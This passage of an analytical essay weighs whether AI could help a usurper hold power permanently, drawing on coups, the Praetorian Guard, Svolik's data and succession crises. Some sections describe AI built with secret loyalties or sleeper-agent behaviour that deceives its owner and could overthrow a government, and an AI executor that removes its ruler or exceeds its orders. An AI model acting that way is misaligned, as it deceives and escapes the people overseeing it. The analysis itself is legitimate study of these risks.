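Ground robots are less advanced. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position and its defenders using only remotely controlled drones and robots. Police in several Chinese cities use patrol robots that film passers-by and give instructions, usually with officers walking beside them. Nobody has reported a government putting down a mass protest with machines that choose whom to attack. Iran's rulers relied on men with guns to crush the uprising of January 2026.

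| Task | What machines could do by 2026 | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Recognise faces, read messages, flag suspects | Visit homes, judge doubtful cases |
| Arrest and detention | Locate a suspect | Seize, transport and guard him |
| Clearing a crowd | Film it, drop tear gas from drones | Control the drones, hold the streets |
| War | Suggest thousands of targets, guide drones to them | Approve strikes, repair equipment, hold territory |
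| Administration | Draft documents, compare records | Make and enforce most decisions |

Arresting people is harder to automate than killing them. A drone can blow up a car, but putting an unwilling person into a van without seriously hurting him takes strength, balance and judgement that robots still lack. A ruler who automated his forces before robots could make arrests might have to choose between ignoring protesters and killing them, and a massacre could turn his remaining human supporters against him.

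### Workers and taxpayers

Workers, as well as enforcers, can bring a ruler down by refusing to obey. In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike against the shah. By the end of the year, production had fallen too low to meet even the country's own needs, and he left in January 1979. His army was still largely intact, but he had lost most of the revenue that paid for the rest of his government.

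Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary people influence their societies both deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and without trying, because economies and states can't run without them. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and household spending accounts for around 70% of output. Even a government that doesn't care about its people therefore has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. Like Hadshar, Kulveit and his co-authors argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to care what its citizens want.

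Kulveit and his co-authors add that even the cruellest regimes of the past relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. They overstate how much this constrained rulers. North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people, and its ruler stayed in power until he died in 2011. Automation might change less under a regime like this than in a rich country whose government depends on skilled taxpayers who can move abroad.

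They expect competition to force companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions to AI, and think leaders who resist will lose out to those who don't. This is different from a usurper getting his way, since a ruler who automated his economy to stop depending on workers might find that he no longer understood or controlled it.

### Fewer people or none

According to Gunitsky, Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half or slightly more of the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Neither country has shown that it can do this.

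Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that such plans would make rulers dependent on a much smaller group, the engineers who build, maintain and retrain the systems. These engineers are hard to replace, and their work is too technical for the ruler to check. When computer specialists began to leave Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government offered them deferments from military service, subsidised mortgages and tax exemptions for their companies. A few months later it excused many of them from mobilisation, while other Russians who threatened to stop work got far less from the government.

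A reader replying to Roff in 2016 drew the opposite conclusion about a different job, riot control. He imagined robots that people steer from a distance. The operators would be unarmed and fewer than the police they replaced. They would work in a few buildings where a small number of armed loyalists could guard them, and computers would record everything they did. All this would make it harder for them to refuse orders than for a policeman in a crowd.

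Both could be right, because leverage depends on how easily a ruler can replace the people he needs. Suppose each of 8,000 police officers has a 10% chance of refusing an order, independently of the rest. About 800 will refuse, and the ruler can manage without them. If he instead depends on five engineers with the same 10% chance of refusing, and needs all five, there is a 41% chance that at least one refuses. If any three can keep the system running, the chance that too few remain is less than 1%. In reality, refusals aren't independent, because people influence one another, as Kuran's thresholds imply. Five engineers who share an office can also agree on a plan far more easily than 8,000 police officers can. Insiders like these might use their power to do more than refuse to work.

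Partial automation could make a ruler less vulnerable to crowds but more vulnerable to a few specialists. Iran's oil workers were a tiny part of the workforce, yet their strike did more damage than much larger strikes elsewhere in the economy. Partial automation also would not secure control for centuries, because each new generation of operators and engineers would have to obey.

With full automation, people could no longer resist a ruler by refusing to work or fight for him. This would require machines that could fight, repair the robots, run the power stations and mines, make the chips and correct one another's faults. The ruler's security would then depend on whether the machines obeyed him and who else could command them. Nobody in 2026 was close to building such machines.

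Even then, the population might resist him. In the discussion under *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, one commenter argues that winning a war is easier than occupying a country afterwards, and that no number of robots could protect mines and factories from sabotage by a truly hostile people. The ruler would therefore still need most people to accept his rule. The commenter allows one exception, a ruler willing to kill or drive out the inhabitants. Past rulers who did that lost their workers and taxpayers, but a ruler with a fully automated army and economy wouldn't need either. His subjects would then be protected mainly by his own unwillingness to do it.

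## Whether insiders could still overthrow the ruler

A force strong enough to defend a ruler against rebels and foreign enemies is also strong enough to remove him, but a weaker one leaves him exposed to those enemies. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Insiders such as generals, bodyguards and ministers are dangerous to a ruler because they can reach him when crowds cannot.

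### The Praetorian Guard

Augustus became Rome's first emperor in 27 BC after winning a civil war. He kept a permanent bodyguard, the Praetorian Guard, made up of nine units of about 500 men each. As a precaution, he kept only three units in Rome at a time and had a separate force of Germans guard the inside of his house. Under his successor, Tiberius, the guard's commander Sejanus brought the units together in one walled camp at the edge of the city.

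In AD 41 officers of the Roman emperor Caligula's guard murdered him. The Senate proclaimed a return to the republic, but the guards found Caligula's uncle Claudius hiding in the palace and made him emperor. He paid them a bonus worth about five years' salary. In 68 their commander promised them money in the name of a rebel general, Galba, and they abandoned the emperor Nero. Galba then refused to pay, and guards bribed by a rival killed him the following January.

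Cassius Dio's *Roman History* (Loeb edition, 1927) describes the Praetorian Guard's most notorious year, 193. Dio was a senator and spent part of that year in fear of the guard. Pertinax had just become emperor with the help of the guard's commander, Laetus, and a promise of 12,000 sesterces to each guardsman. He paid them but also stopped them from plundering. After he had ruled for 87 days, about 200 of them marched into the palace with drawn swords. Dio thinks Pertinax had enough loyal troops nearby to kill them, but nobody barred their way and the palace servants opened the doors. Pertinax went out to reason with them, and they cut off his head.

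Two men then bid for the throne at the guards' camp. Pertinax's father-in-law offered 20,000 sesterces a soldier, and Didius Julianus won with 25,000. But Septimius Severus, who commanded three legions on the Danube, marched on Rome, and the guards had grown too soft to fight him. He promised not to harm them if they gave up Pertinax's killers, which they did. The Senate condemned Julianus to death, and he died after 66 days in power. Severus replaced the entire guard with men from his own army. In 217 one of the new guard's commanders arranged the murder of Severus's son, the emperor Caracalla, and took his place.

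The guards were a constant danger to individual emperors but hardly threatened the office itself, because their jobs and pay depended on there being an emperor.

### How dictators lose power

*The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, by the political scientist Milan Svolik, examines how 316 dictators were forced out between 1946 and 2008. It excludes those who died naturally or left under the rules, such as through an election or hereditary succession. Svolik could establish the cause in 303 cases.

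| What removed the dictator | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders removed more dictators than any other group, even not counting dictators who lasted less than a year. Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. One such coup came in 1964, when Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership replaced him with Leonid Brezhnev.

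The table's categories overlap. Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu is counted as overthrown by an uprising, but the crowds won in December 1989 only after the army stopped shooting at them. Insiders may also respond to an uprising by removing the ruler before the crowd does. The figures are still strong evidence that a usurper should watch his colleagues at least as closely as his subjects.

### Why allies may fail to stop him

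A dictator usually needs allies to govern, and they expect a share of the power. Svolik argues that this arrangement is unstable because of the commitment problem that all usurpers face and because either side may use violence. If the dictator takes more than his share, his allies can punish him only by rebelling.

A rebellion might fail, so allies may put up with a small loss. Suppose, in an invented and much simplified case, that an ally's position is worth ten units to him and that each power grab by the dictator takes one. A successful rebellion would restore all ten, while a failed one would leave him with nothing. His chance of success starts at 80% and falls by 15 percentage points after each grab he tolerates. Rebelling against the first grab is worth eight units on average, but accepting it leaves him with nine. At the second grab, rebelling is worth 6.5 and accepting leaves him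 with eight. At the third, the figures are five and seven. He gives way each time, and after five grabs he has lost half his position and has only a 5% chance of winning.

An ally who foresaw all this would rebel at once, but he may not notice the ruler's first power grab or may take it for a misunderstanding. Svolik therefore expects most dictators to remain "contested", meaning that their allies could still overthrow them. A few succeed in several grabs and become "established" autocrats, whose allies no longer pose a credible threat. His article *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* describes the same two outcomes.

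Established autocrats do not have to fear their inner circle, but they can still lose power in other ways. A foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died after a stroke.

Secrecy helps a dictator take power from his allies, and regular meetings make secrecy harder to keep. If a ruling council has fixed membership and rules, its members can see when he bypasses it. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that dictators accept such councils because they make power-sharing more stable. The allies have less reason to rebel over a false rumour, so the dictator is safer. But a council only gives its members information, and they must still be strong enough to act on it.

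### Coup-proofing and its cost

Rulers try to prevent coups by dividing their armed forces, a practice that political scientists call coup-proofing. A ruler may set up a second army to watch the first, stop officers in different branches from talking to one another, or promote men for loyalty instead of skill. He may put relatives in command or recruit from a group that would suffer if he fell, as Saddam Hussein did in relying heavily on Iraq's Sunni Arab minority. Purges are a cruder method. Stalin had three of the Soviet Union's five marshals arrested in 1937 and 1938, and none survived.

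According to the research Powell (2017) reviews, these methods make coups less likely. But a ruler who fears a coup may keep his most trusted troops in the capital even when rebels are gathering elsewhere, which leaves him less protected against civil war.

A ruler who coup-proofs his army also tends to fight foreign wars badly. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, argue that coup-proofing discourages initiative and makes it hard for units to work together, and conclude that the more a country does it relative to its opponent, the worse its army performs. Narang and Talmadge, in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, found that states that coup-proofed were substantially less likely to win, even after allowing for their resources and type of government. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military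 Affairs*, Narang and Talmadge asked thirteen questions about each country at the time of a war, such as whether an intelligence service spied on the army and whether the army had recently repressed dissent. Many of the things they asked about happen in countries that are already unstable, so the study cannot prove that coup-proofing itself caused the defeats.

Iraq's war with Iran, which began in 1980, shows the trade-off more clearly. Saddam kept the Republican Guard, his most trusted force, mainly to protect himself in Baghdad. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in February 1986, he greatly enlarged the Guard, opened it to recruits from outside his home region and gave its commanders more freedom. In April 1988 it helped retake Faw in less than two days. Better organisation was only part of the reason, because Iraq also used chemical weapons there and Iran was exhausted. *Recouping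 after Coup-Proofing* describes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, along with alliances, as common ways for rulers to make up for armies they have deliberately weakened.

Saddam survived this relaxation, which is less surprising than it seems, because a general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) make this point in *The Guardianship Dilemma*. In their model, an army's chance of winning depends on its strength compared with its opponent's. Suppose a general has three units of force and the ruler keeps one for his own protection, so a coup would succeed three times in four. Suppose also that loyal service is worth half as much to the general as ruling, and that attempting a coup does him harm equal to a tenth of the value of ruling.

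If the enemy has one unit of force, the general has a three in four chance of beating it. Loyalty is then worth 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.38, to him, and a coup is worth 0.75 × 0.75 − 0.1, or about 0.46, so he rebels. If the enemy has six units, his chance of beating it is only one in three. Loyalty is then worth about 0.17 and a coup 0.15, so he stays loyal. The ruler is in danger when he misjudges the enemy. If he arms the general against six units and the general knows there is only one, the general will use those arms to rebel.

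*When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Talmadge and Piplani, 2016) supports part of this argument, finding that the risk of a coup falls during a long war between states. The Praetorians' experience in 193 also fits, because they killed one emperor and installed another but could not defend him against Severus. In the model, a usurper with no serious enemies is less safe, because his generals could overthrow him and then enjoy power in peace.

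### How many supporters a ruler needs

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues developed the theory of the winning coalition, which Heather Roff applied to autonomous weapons. They compare the size of this coalition with that of the selectorate, the people from whom a ruler could draw replacements.

Suppose a ruler needs 100 supporters and pays each of them $1 million a year. A challenger asks them to switch sides, but once in office he will choose his own 100. If he can choose from 10,000 people, each defector has a 1% chance of a lasting place, worth $10,000 a year on average. The supporters will therefore stay with the ruler even if he cuts their pay sharply. If only 200 people could fill the 100 places, each defector's chance would be 50%, worth $500,000 a year on average, and the ruler would have to pay his supporters much more to keep them.

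A ruler who needs millions of supporters cannot offer each of them a large bribe. He has to offer things that benefit everyone, such as roads or safe streets, and a challenger can promise those too. The theory therefore predicts that a ruler will last longest when he needs few supporters and has many possible replacements for them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* that rulers change their institutions to share power more widely when they fear a revolution and to concentrate it when they fear a coup.

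Advanced AI could reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs and make replacements for them almost unlimited. On this theory, that would help a usurper greatly. But the theory treats supporters as interchangeable. A palace guard with a sword is harder to ignore than a tax collector, and an engineer who controls an army's software might be harder still.

### Who could command AI forces

Soldiers can overthrow a ruler partly because they have ambitions of their own. A machine army that reliably obeyed one man would have none, so he could make it as strong as he liked without risking a coup, and the guardianship dilemma would disappear. Suppose a ruler faced a 5% yearly risk of being forced out, with insiders responsible for 68% of it, as in Svolik's figures. If AI removed the risk from insiders and nothing else changed, his yearly risk would fall to 1.6%, and his chance of avoiding removal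 for thirty years would rise from 21% to about 62%. But a regime that faced the remaining risk for three centuries would have less than a 1% chance of surviving.

The ruler would first have to stay in power through the change from human to automated forces. Generals can see how a robot army would affect them, which gives them a reason to remove him before it arrives. But if he buys the robots gradually, no single purchase may seem worth a rebellion, as in the example of the ten units. Competition with a foreign power would give him a good excuse to buy them, as in the robot-soldier scenario by Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought.

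Rulers could then face the guardianship dilemma with the engineers on whom Gunitsky and Schneier expect them to depend. The people who protect the machines from intruders or run their data centres could also gain power over the machines without commanding any soldiers.

The builders could give a system a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve its owner while working for somebody else. Davidson and his colleagues think the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to do this. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of AI "sleeper agents" that hide their real goals until they can act on them. A secret loyalty could also spread to later systems, because AI will probably help design them. Forethought's main concern is a company chief who overthrows a lawful government, but a usurper who buys his army from such a company could be overthrown in the same way.

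Human conspirators have to meet, and any of them may talk. In 193 Pertinax's guards muttered openly in the Senate before they killed him. Software with a hidden loyalty would give fewer warnings, and copies of one compromised system could make up a whole army. But the demonstrations do not prove that anyone could get such a system past inspectors with full access and plenty of time, though an impatient ruler might not give inspectors either one.

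A ruler who relies on an AI system would keep depending on the people who update it. Each new version gives them another chance to change whom it obeys. He could refuse all updates once he had a system he trusted, but it would become outdated and easier to attack. Suppliers can also disable their products. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol, and much of it was useless when it reached Chechnya because somebody had locked it remotely.

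Davidson and his colleagues recommend that democracies buy military AI from several independent suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A usurper could impose the same limits on everyone except himself. Like coup-proofing a human army, this might weaken his forces if the rival systems could not share information or fight together.

Machines built to attack any unit that disobeyed the ruler might protect him better than human soldiers, who often wait during a coup to see who is winning. The machines would not hesitate, but that means a false alarm could start a battle inside his own army.

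The ruler might try to replace the engineers with AI as well. A system he trusted could inspect the others and write their updates. But he would need somebody's help to find out whether that first system was loyal, and he might have no way to tell an honest expert from a traitor. He would also have to trust the system not to exceed its orders. If he got one reliable system, he could use it to check everything else. The engineers' power would therefore be greatest during the change to automated forces and might not last.

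### Could the founders of a seizure share power?

Several people may need to cooperate to seize power, for example a president, a general and the head of an AI company. Each would then have to worry that the others might eliminate them. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) describes a model of this situation. In the model, nobody can make a binding promise, and any group within the coalition that is stronger than the rest can eliminate them and divide the gains among its own members in proportion to their strength.

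In the model, two partners of unequal strength cannot last, because the stronger will eliminate the weaker. Three partners with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 can last, because any two who eliminated the third would leave the weaker of them to be eliminated next, so he refuses to take part. If there is a fourth partner with a strength of 10, the other three eliminate him, since they have a combined strength of 12 and can trust one another afterwards. The paper that introduced the model compares him to Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief, whose colleagues arrested him less than four months after Stalin died in March 1953.

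Stalin was safer than Beria because his subordinates' fear of one another protected him. If a leader has a strength of 20 and his four subordinates have a combined strength of 22, the four could overpower him together. But one subordinate, with a strength of 10, knows that the other three, with a combined 12, would eliminate him next, so he will not join them, and all five remain.

Rome had a similar pact before it had emperors. In 43 BC Octavian (the future Augustus), Mark Antony and Lepidus took joint control of the state. Octavian pushed out Lepidus, by far the weakest of the three, in 36 BC. The other two then went to war, and Octavian defeated Antony at Actium in 31 BC.

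AI might provide the independent enforcer that such partners have lacked. Three founders could build an army that acted only when two of them agreed and that protected each of them from the others. Each would bring his own experts to check that the machines followed these rules. The reader who replied to Roff on Duck of Minerva suggested that cryptography might help control who can command automated forces, but expected that it would be very hard to oversee how very powerful AI was programmed. Cryptography can prove that two founders approved an order, but the machine receiving it could still be secretly programmed to obey the third.

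The founder whose company built the systems would have a large advantage here, because the other founders' experts might not understand them as well as his own. The founders would also have to agree in advance on how to handle emergencies and change the rules. Requiring all three to approve every decision would let one founder paralyse the army during an attack, while requiring only two would let them expel the third. Even a perfectly enforced agreement would cover only the forces the founders knew about, so any of them could try to build another army in secret.

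Reliable promises could also make some pacts less stable. In the group with strengths of 3, 4 and 5, the weakest man refuses to join a plot because his partner would eliminate him afterwards. If AI could guarantee his safety, he would have no reason to refuse, and any two founders who privately agreed first could remove the third. To prevent this, all three would have to bind themselves at the same moment. The same guarantees could help plotters against an established dictator if they could get AI systems he did not control. In the group of five, the man with a strength of 10 would no longer have to fear the other three, and the four of them could remove the leader.

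## Whether control survives the ruler's death or change of mind

Even a ruler whose generals and ministers never overthrow him will die, and preparing for his death is dangerous. If he names an heir, ambitious officials gather around the heir, who then has followers and a reason to take power early. If he names nobody, his supporters cannot count on being rewarded for their loyalty after he dies, and they may fight one another for his place. The political scientist John Herz called this the "crown-prince problem" in 1952.

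### Cromwell's son and Kim's son

Oliver Cromwell took power in England in April 1653, when he had soldiers expel Parliament, and he became Lord Protector that December. Many people expected John Lambert, an able and popular general, to succeed him. But Lambert refused to swear loyalty to the Protector in 1657, and Cromwell dismissed him. A new constitution let Cromwell choose his successor. He seems to have named his son Richard, by word of mouth, only in the last days before his death on 3 September 1658.

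Richard Cromwell was 31 and had almost no military experience. He inherited a debt of about £2 million and an army whose pay was months late. When Parliament tried to bring the army under its control, the senior officers told Richard to dissolve Parliament. Hardly any soldiers would defend him, so he gave in. He resigned in May 1659, less than nine months after his father's death. The officers could not agree on a government to replace him. General George Monck marched his own troops from Scotland to London, and Charles II returned as king in May 1660.

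Kim Il-sung, who had ruled North Korea since its foundation in 1948, spent twenty years preparing his son Kim Jong-il to succeed him. The ruling party privately accepted Kim Jong-il as heir in 1974 and presented him to the public in 1980, and he became supreme commander of the army in 1991. By the time his father died in July 1994, he already ran much of the state. His power posed little threat to his father, because his claim to rule depended on the worship of Kim Il-sung.

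Kim Jong-il had much less time to prepare his son. He had a stroke in 2008, made Kim Jong-un a general in 2010 and died in December 2011. Kim Jong-un, still in his twenties, dismissed the army's chief of staff within a year and had his uncle Jang Song-thaek executed in 2013. In 2017 assassins killed his half-brother with a nerve agent at Kuala Lumpur airport. Kim Jong-un has taken his daughter to missile tests and parades since 2022, and South Korean intelligence officials think she is his likely heir.

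Aristotle thought the heirs of tyrants lost power almost at once, while Hume thought a usurper's family became safer with time. The Cromwells fit Aristotle's claim and the Kims fit Hume's. Preparation explains part of the difference, but Kim Jong Un succeeded his father in 2011 after only three years of it. By then North Korean officials had lived under the family for six decades and had no obvious alternative to support. England's officers commanded an army that had already removed one government, and many of them had never wanted a hereditary ruler.

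### Why an eldest son can afford to wait

European monarchies gradually adopted primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits. *Delivering Stability* (Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell, 2014) examines its effects on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Fewer monarchs lost their thrones by force in states that practised primogeniture than in states where nobles elected the king or the crown passed to a brother.

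They argue that primogeniture gives the elite a known successor who is young enough to wait. Suppose a king is 50, everyone lives to 65, and a rebellion has a 60% chance of success. His son is 20. If the son waits, he will rule for 30 years, from the age of 35. If he rebels now, he has a 60% chance of ruling for 45 years, or 27 on average, and he may die in the attempt. If the heir were instead the king's 48-year-old brother, he would have a much stronger reason to rebel, because waiting would give him only two years on the throne and rebelling would give him about ten on average.

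This evidence doesn't establish that primogeniture made states last, because strong kings could impose it more easily than weak ones. Nearly every surviving European monarchy had adopted it by 1801, but this may be because states that lasted were more likely to adopt it. A later study by Kokkonen and Sundell used the natural deaths of monarchs, whose timing is closer to random. It found that a king's death substantially raised the risk of civil war, and that hereditary succession reduced this risk.

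A usurper can adopt primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, but other people have to believe he is entitled to do so. Even if they do, the rule settles only who inherits, and the son may be incompetent or want different things from his father.

### What follows a dictator's death

Studies of modern dictators seem to disagree about how much a ruler's death matters. *When Dictators Die* (2016), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in roughly nine cases out of ten.

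The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found much larger effects. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), they studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Economic growth rose or fell by more than chance would explain after autocrats died, but did not change detectably after democratic leaders died. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), they compared successful and failed assassination attempts. A move to democracy was about 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was killed than after one survived an attempt.

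The studies measure different things. A regime can survive its leader's death and then reverse his policies, as China's did after Mao died in 1976. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz would count that as continuity, while Jones and Olken would look for the effect on growth. Dictators who die of old age in office also differ from those who are assassinated. A dictator who dies of old age has usually defeated his rivals and built a reliable organisation, and his colleagues have often had years to agree on a successor as he declined, whereas an assassination gives them no warning. Part of the gap between successful and failed assassinations may also arise because dictators who narrowly escape death become more repressive.

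Even a regime with a high chance of surviving each succession faces a large risk of falling over a long period. If a regime had a 92% chance of surviving each succession, changed leaders every 15 years and faced no other danger, it would have about a 19% chance of lasting 300 years.

### The Soviet Union from Stalin to Gorbachev

Communist rule survived Joseph Stalin's death in March 1953, but his successors changed how they ruled. That same month they announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. In February 1956 Nikita Khrushchev, by then the party's leader, denounced Stalin in a closed speech to a party congress. He told the delegates that 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee chosen in 1934 had been arrested and shot.

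That figure helps to explain the change, because Stalin's terror had been so dangerous to senior communists that the survivors had a personal reason to end it. When several of them tried and failed to remove Khrushchev in 1957, he let them live, and made one of them, Stalin's former foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov, ambassador to Mongolia. When his colleagues did remove Khrushchev in 1964, they gave him a pension.

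These men still put down dissent by force. Khrushchev sent tanks to crush the Hungarian uprising in 1956, and soldiers shot dead about 25 people during a strike in the southern Russian city of Novocherkassk in 1962. Leonid Brezhnev invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. But Stalin's successors killed far fewer people than he had, and the party's hold on power looked secure.

Brezhnev died in November 1982, and his two elderly successors had both died by March 1985. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, then chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. He had risen with the help of Yuri Andropov, a former head of the KGB security service. His colleagues wanted a more energetic leader who could revive the economy, but few foresaw how far he would go. He allowed newspapers to criticise the government and held contested elections in 1989. That year he refused to use the Soviet army to save the communist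 governments of Eastern Europe. In March 1990 the party gave up its legal monopoly of power.

Hard-liners in Gorbachev's government tried to stop him in August 1991, two days before he was due to sign a treaty giving the Soviet republics much more independence. The plotters included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. On 18 August they confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea, and the next morning they sent tanks into Moscow.

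The plotters had failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, who had won Russia's presidential election in June. He climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and called for a general strike, and tens of thousands of people came to protect the building. Some army units joined him. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the parliament, and none of the plotters seemed willing to take responsibility for a massacre. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles. The defence minister withdrew his troops on 21 August.

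Gorbachev resigned as party leader three days later, and the Soviet parliament soon suspended the party's activities. He resigned as president on 25 December, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist. The party had held power for almost 74 years. It lost power after its leader changed his aims, and by the time other leaders tried to undo that change, they could not do so even though they controlled every armed service.

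### Caplan's reading of the Soviet collapse

Bryan Caplan thinks better succession planning could have saved the Soviet regime. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he argues that totalitarian governments softened because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for the old policies, even though they could have continued. He concedes that Khrushchev's change of direction may have been impossible to foresee. But he says the Politburo could have avoided Gorbachev by considering only hard-liners, and Mao could have protected his own policies by killing Deng Xiaoping, who later reversed many of them. On the blog Econlib (2009), Caplan claimed that Soviet communism "could have lasted forever" with strict internal security and nuclear weapons.

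Several readers replied that the economy had left Gorbachev little choice. They pointed to empty shops, and to low oil prices that made it hard to pay for imported food. But Cuba and North Korea survived worse economic collapses in the 1990s, so shortages alone do not explain why the party lost power. One reader suggested that Viktor Grishin, the Moscow party chief, might have turned the Soviet Union into something like today's Belarus, stagnant but intact. The economic explanation fits fairly well with Caplan's, because economic trouble gave the Politburo a reason to choose a reformer, and the reformer proved unwilling to use much violence to preserve the system.

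Choosing only hard-liners is harder than Caplan suggests. Gorbachev had spent three decades in the party saying what it expected him to say. Kuran's point about people hiding their views under dictatorship applies to officials too, perhaps especially to ambitious ones. Caplan recognises this, and it makes him doubt that better surveillance of the public would prolong totalitarian rule. He notes that after Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the country in fear, and the threat came from secret sceptics inside the party.

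He therefore thinks that, technologically, "the great danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession." Governments might use brain scans to expose sceptical officials, drugs to make people docile, and genetic selection to breed loyal citizens. Life extension would make succession unnecessary by letting the original ruler stay.

In a comment reproduced in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, a reader asks why successors lost their nerve so often. Caplan attributes much of this to what senior officials learned about life abroad. Their experience at home probably mattered too. Khrushchev had lived in fear of Stalin, and Mao had purged Deng twice in ten years. The Kims, who have not softened in the same way, inherited power from fathers who had protected them. If this is right, terror that threatens the ruler's own colleagues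 tends to produce successors who want to end it.

### Rulers who do not age

The average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at around 55, according to Nyrup in *The Case Against Eternal Life*. Longer lives are one possible reason.

Caplan thinks a cure for ageing could make a dictator's rule last far longer. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died and faced no serious threat from inside their regimes in their last years, so he finds it reasonable to believe that both would still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, report that Caplan put the chance at 80% for Stalin. An 80% chance would require Stalin's risk of losing power to be only about 0.3% a year for 65 years.

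Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, disagreed in the same interview. He had used a database of political leaders to estimate how age affects a dictator's chance of losing power. When he removed the effect of age, the average dictator, who stays in power for about 12 years, lasted only four years longer. He said the risk of losing power is high at first, falls as the ruler gets rid of competitors, and later rises slowly, partly because of ageing. Relatively few dictators die of natural causes, and most are removed by the people around them. Sandberg called this "a little statistical model", and he does not seem to have published it.

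Even if his estimate is right on average, Caplan's fear could still be justified. Suppose 95 of 100 dictators face a 10% yearly risk of removal, the other five face a 1% risk, and old age kills anyone who has ruled for 30 years.

| Dictators (invented figures) | Yearly risk of removal | Average years in power with ageing | Without ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 insecure | 10% | about 9.6 | 10 |
| 5 secure | 1% | about 26 | 100 |
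| All 100 | | about 10.4 | 14.5 |

Ending ageing adds about four years to the average rule overall, as in Sandberg's model, but almost quadruples the average for the secure five. About two of them would still be in power after a century. Those few matter much more than the average to someone worried about very long rule.

Both men also assume that the other dangers would stay roughly the same, but an ageless ruler would change how everyone around him behaves. The 20-year-old prince in the earlier example could wait because his father would die. If his father never aged, the prince would gain nothing by waiting and would have the same reason to rebel as the king's brother. Sandberg similarly says that a dictator's colleagues may get fed up with waiting. On the other hand, supporters would no longer have to worry about who came next, which is one of their reasons to desert an old ruler. Which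 effect is larger probably depends on whether the ruler's colleagues can still overthrow him, because their impatience would not threaten him if AI had already taken that ability away.

### AI executors

80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could give an AI control of the army, surveillance and cybersecurity, with instructions to keep pursuing his goals after he dies. The regime could then outlast him without an heir.

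Rulers have usually had little power after their deaths. In the winter of 1922–23 Lenin, who was seriously ill, dictated notes recommending that the party remove Stalin as general secretary. After Lenin's death in January 1924, his colleagues had the notes read to delegates at a party congress and kept Stalin in his post. Lenin needed other people to carry out his wishes, and they had their own reasons not to. An AI executor with its own forces would not need the agreement of a dead ruler's colleagues.

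If the executor already controlled the army during the ruler's lifetime, it would recreate the crown-prince problem, because he would have an heir capable of removing him. An AI that pursued only his stated goals might decide that it could achieve them better without him, particularly if he began to have second thoughts. If the executor took control only at his death, somebody or something would have to confirm that he was dead and hand over the weapons, and insiders could interfere. A gradual handover would reduce the risk of interference but increase the risk that the executor would remove him. The executor would also have to stay faithful to his values for as long as it ruled.

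AI executors may be likelier than longer lives to make one man's values permanent. A living dictator with obedient AI could still redirect his regime whenever he changed his mind, and Finnveden and his colleagues concede in their report for Forethought that almost nobody may be willing to give up that ability. But a mortal ruler could use executors to bind everyone who came after him without giving up any freedom during his own life.

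80,000 Hours thinks a dictator who tried to entrench himself permanently would probably fail even if the technology made it possible, and gives him a 5% chance of success. It puts the overall chance of stable totalitarianism arising over roughly the next century below 1%. Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. All three figures are based on little more than judgement.

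### Would a secure ruler relax?

A ruler who lived for centuries could change his mind many times. If he had a constant 0.5% chance each year of deciding to give up power, he would have a 78% chance of doing so within 300 years. But the yearly chance could fall as he became more set in his ways, and he could also change for the worse.

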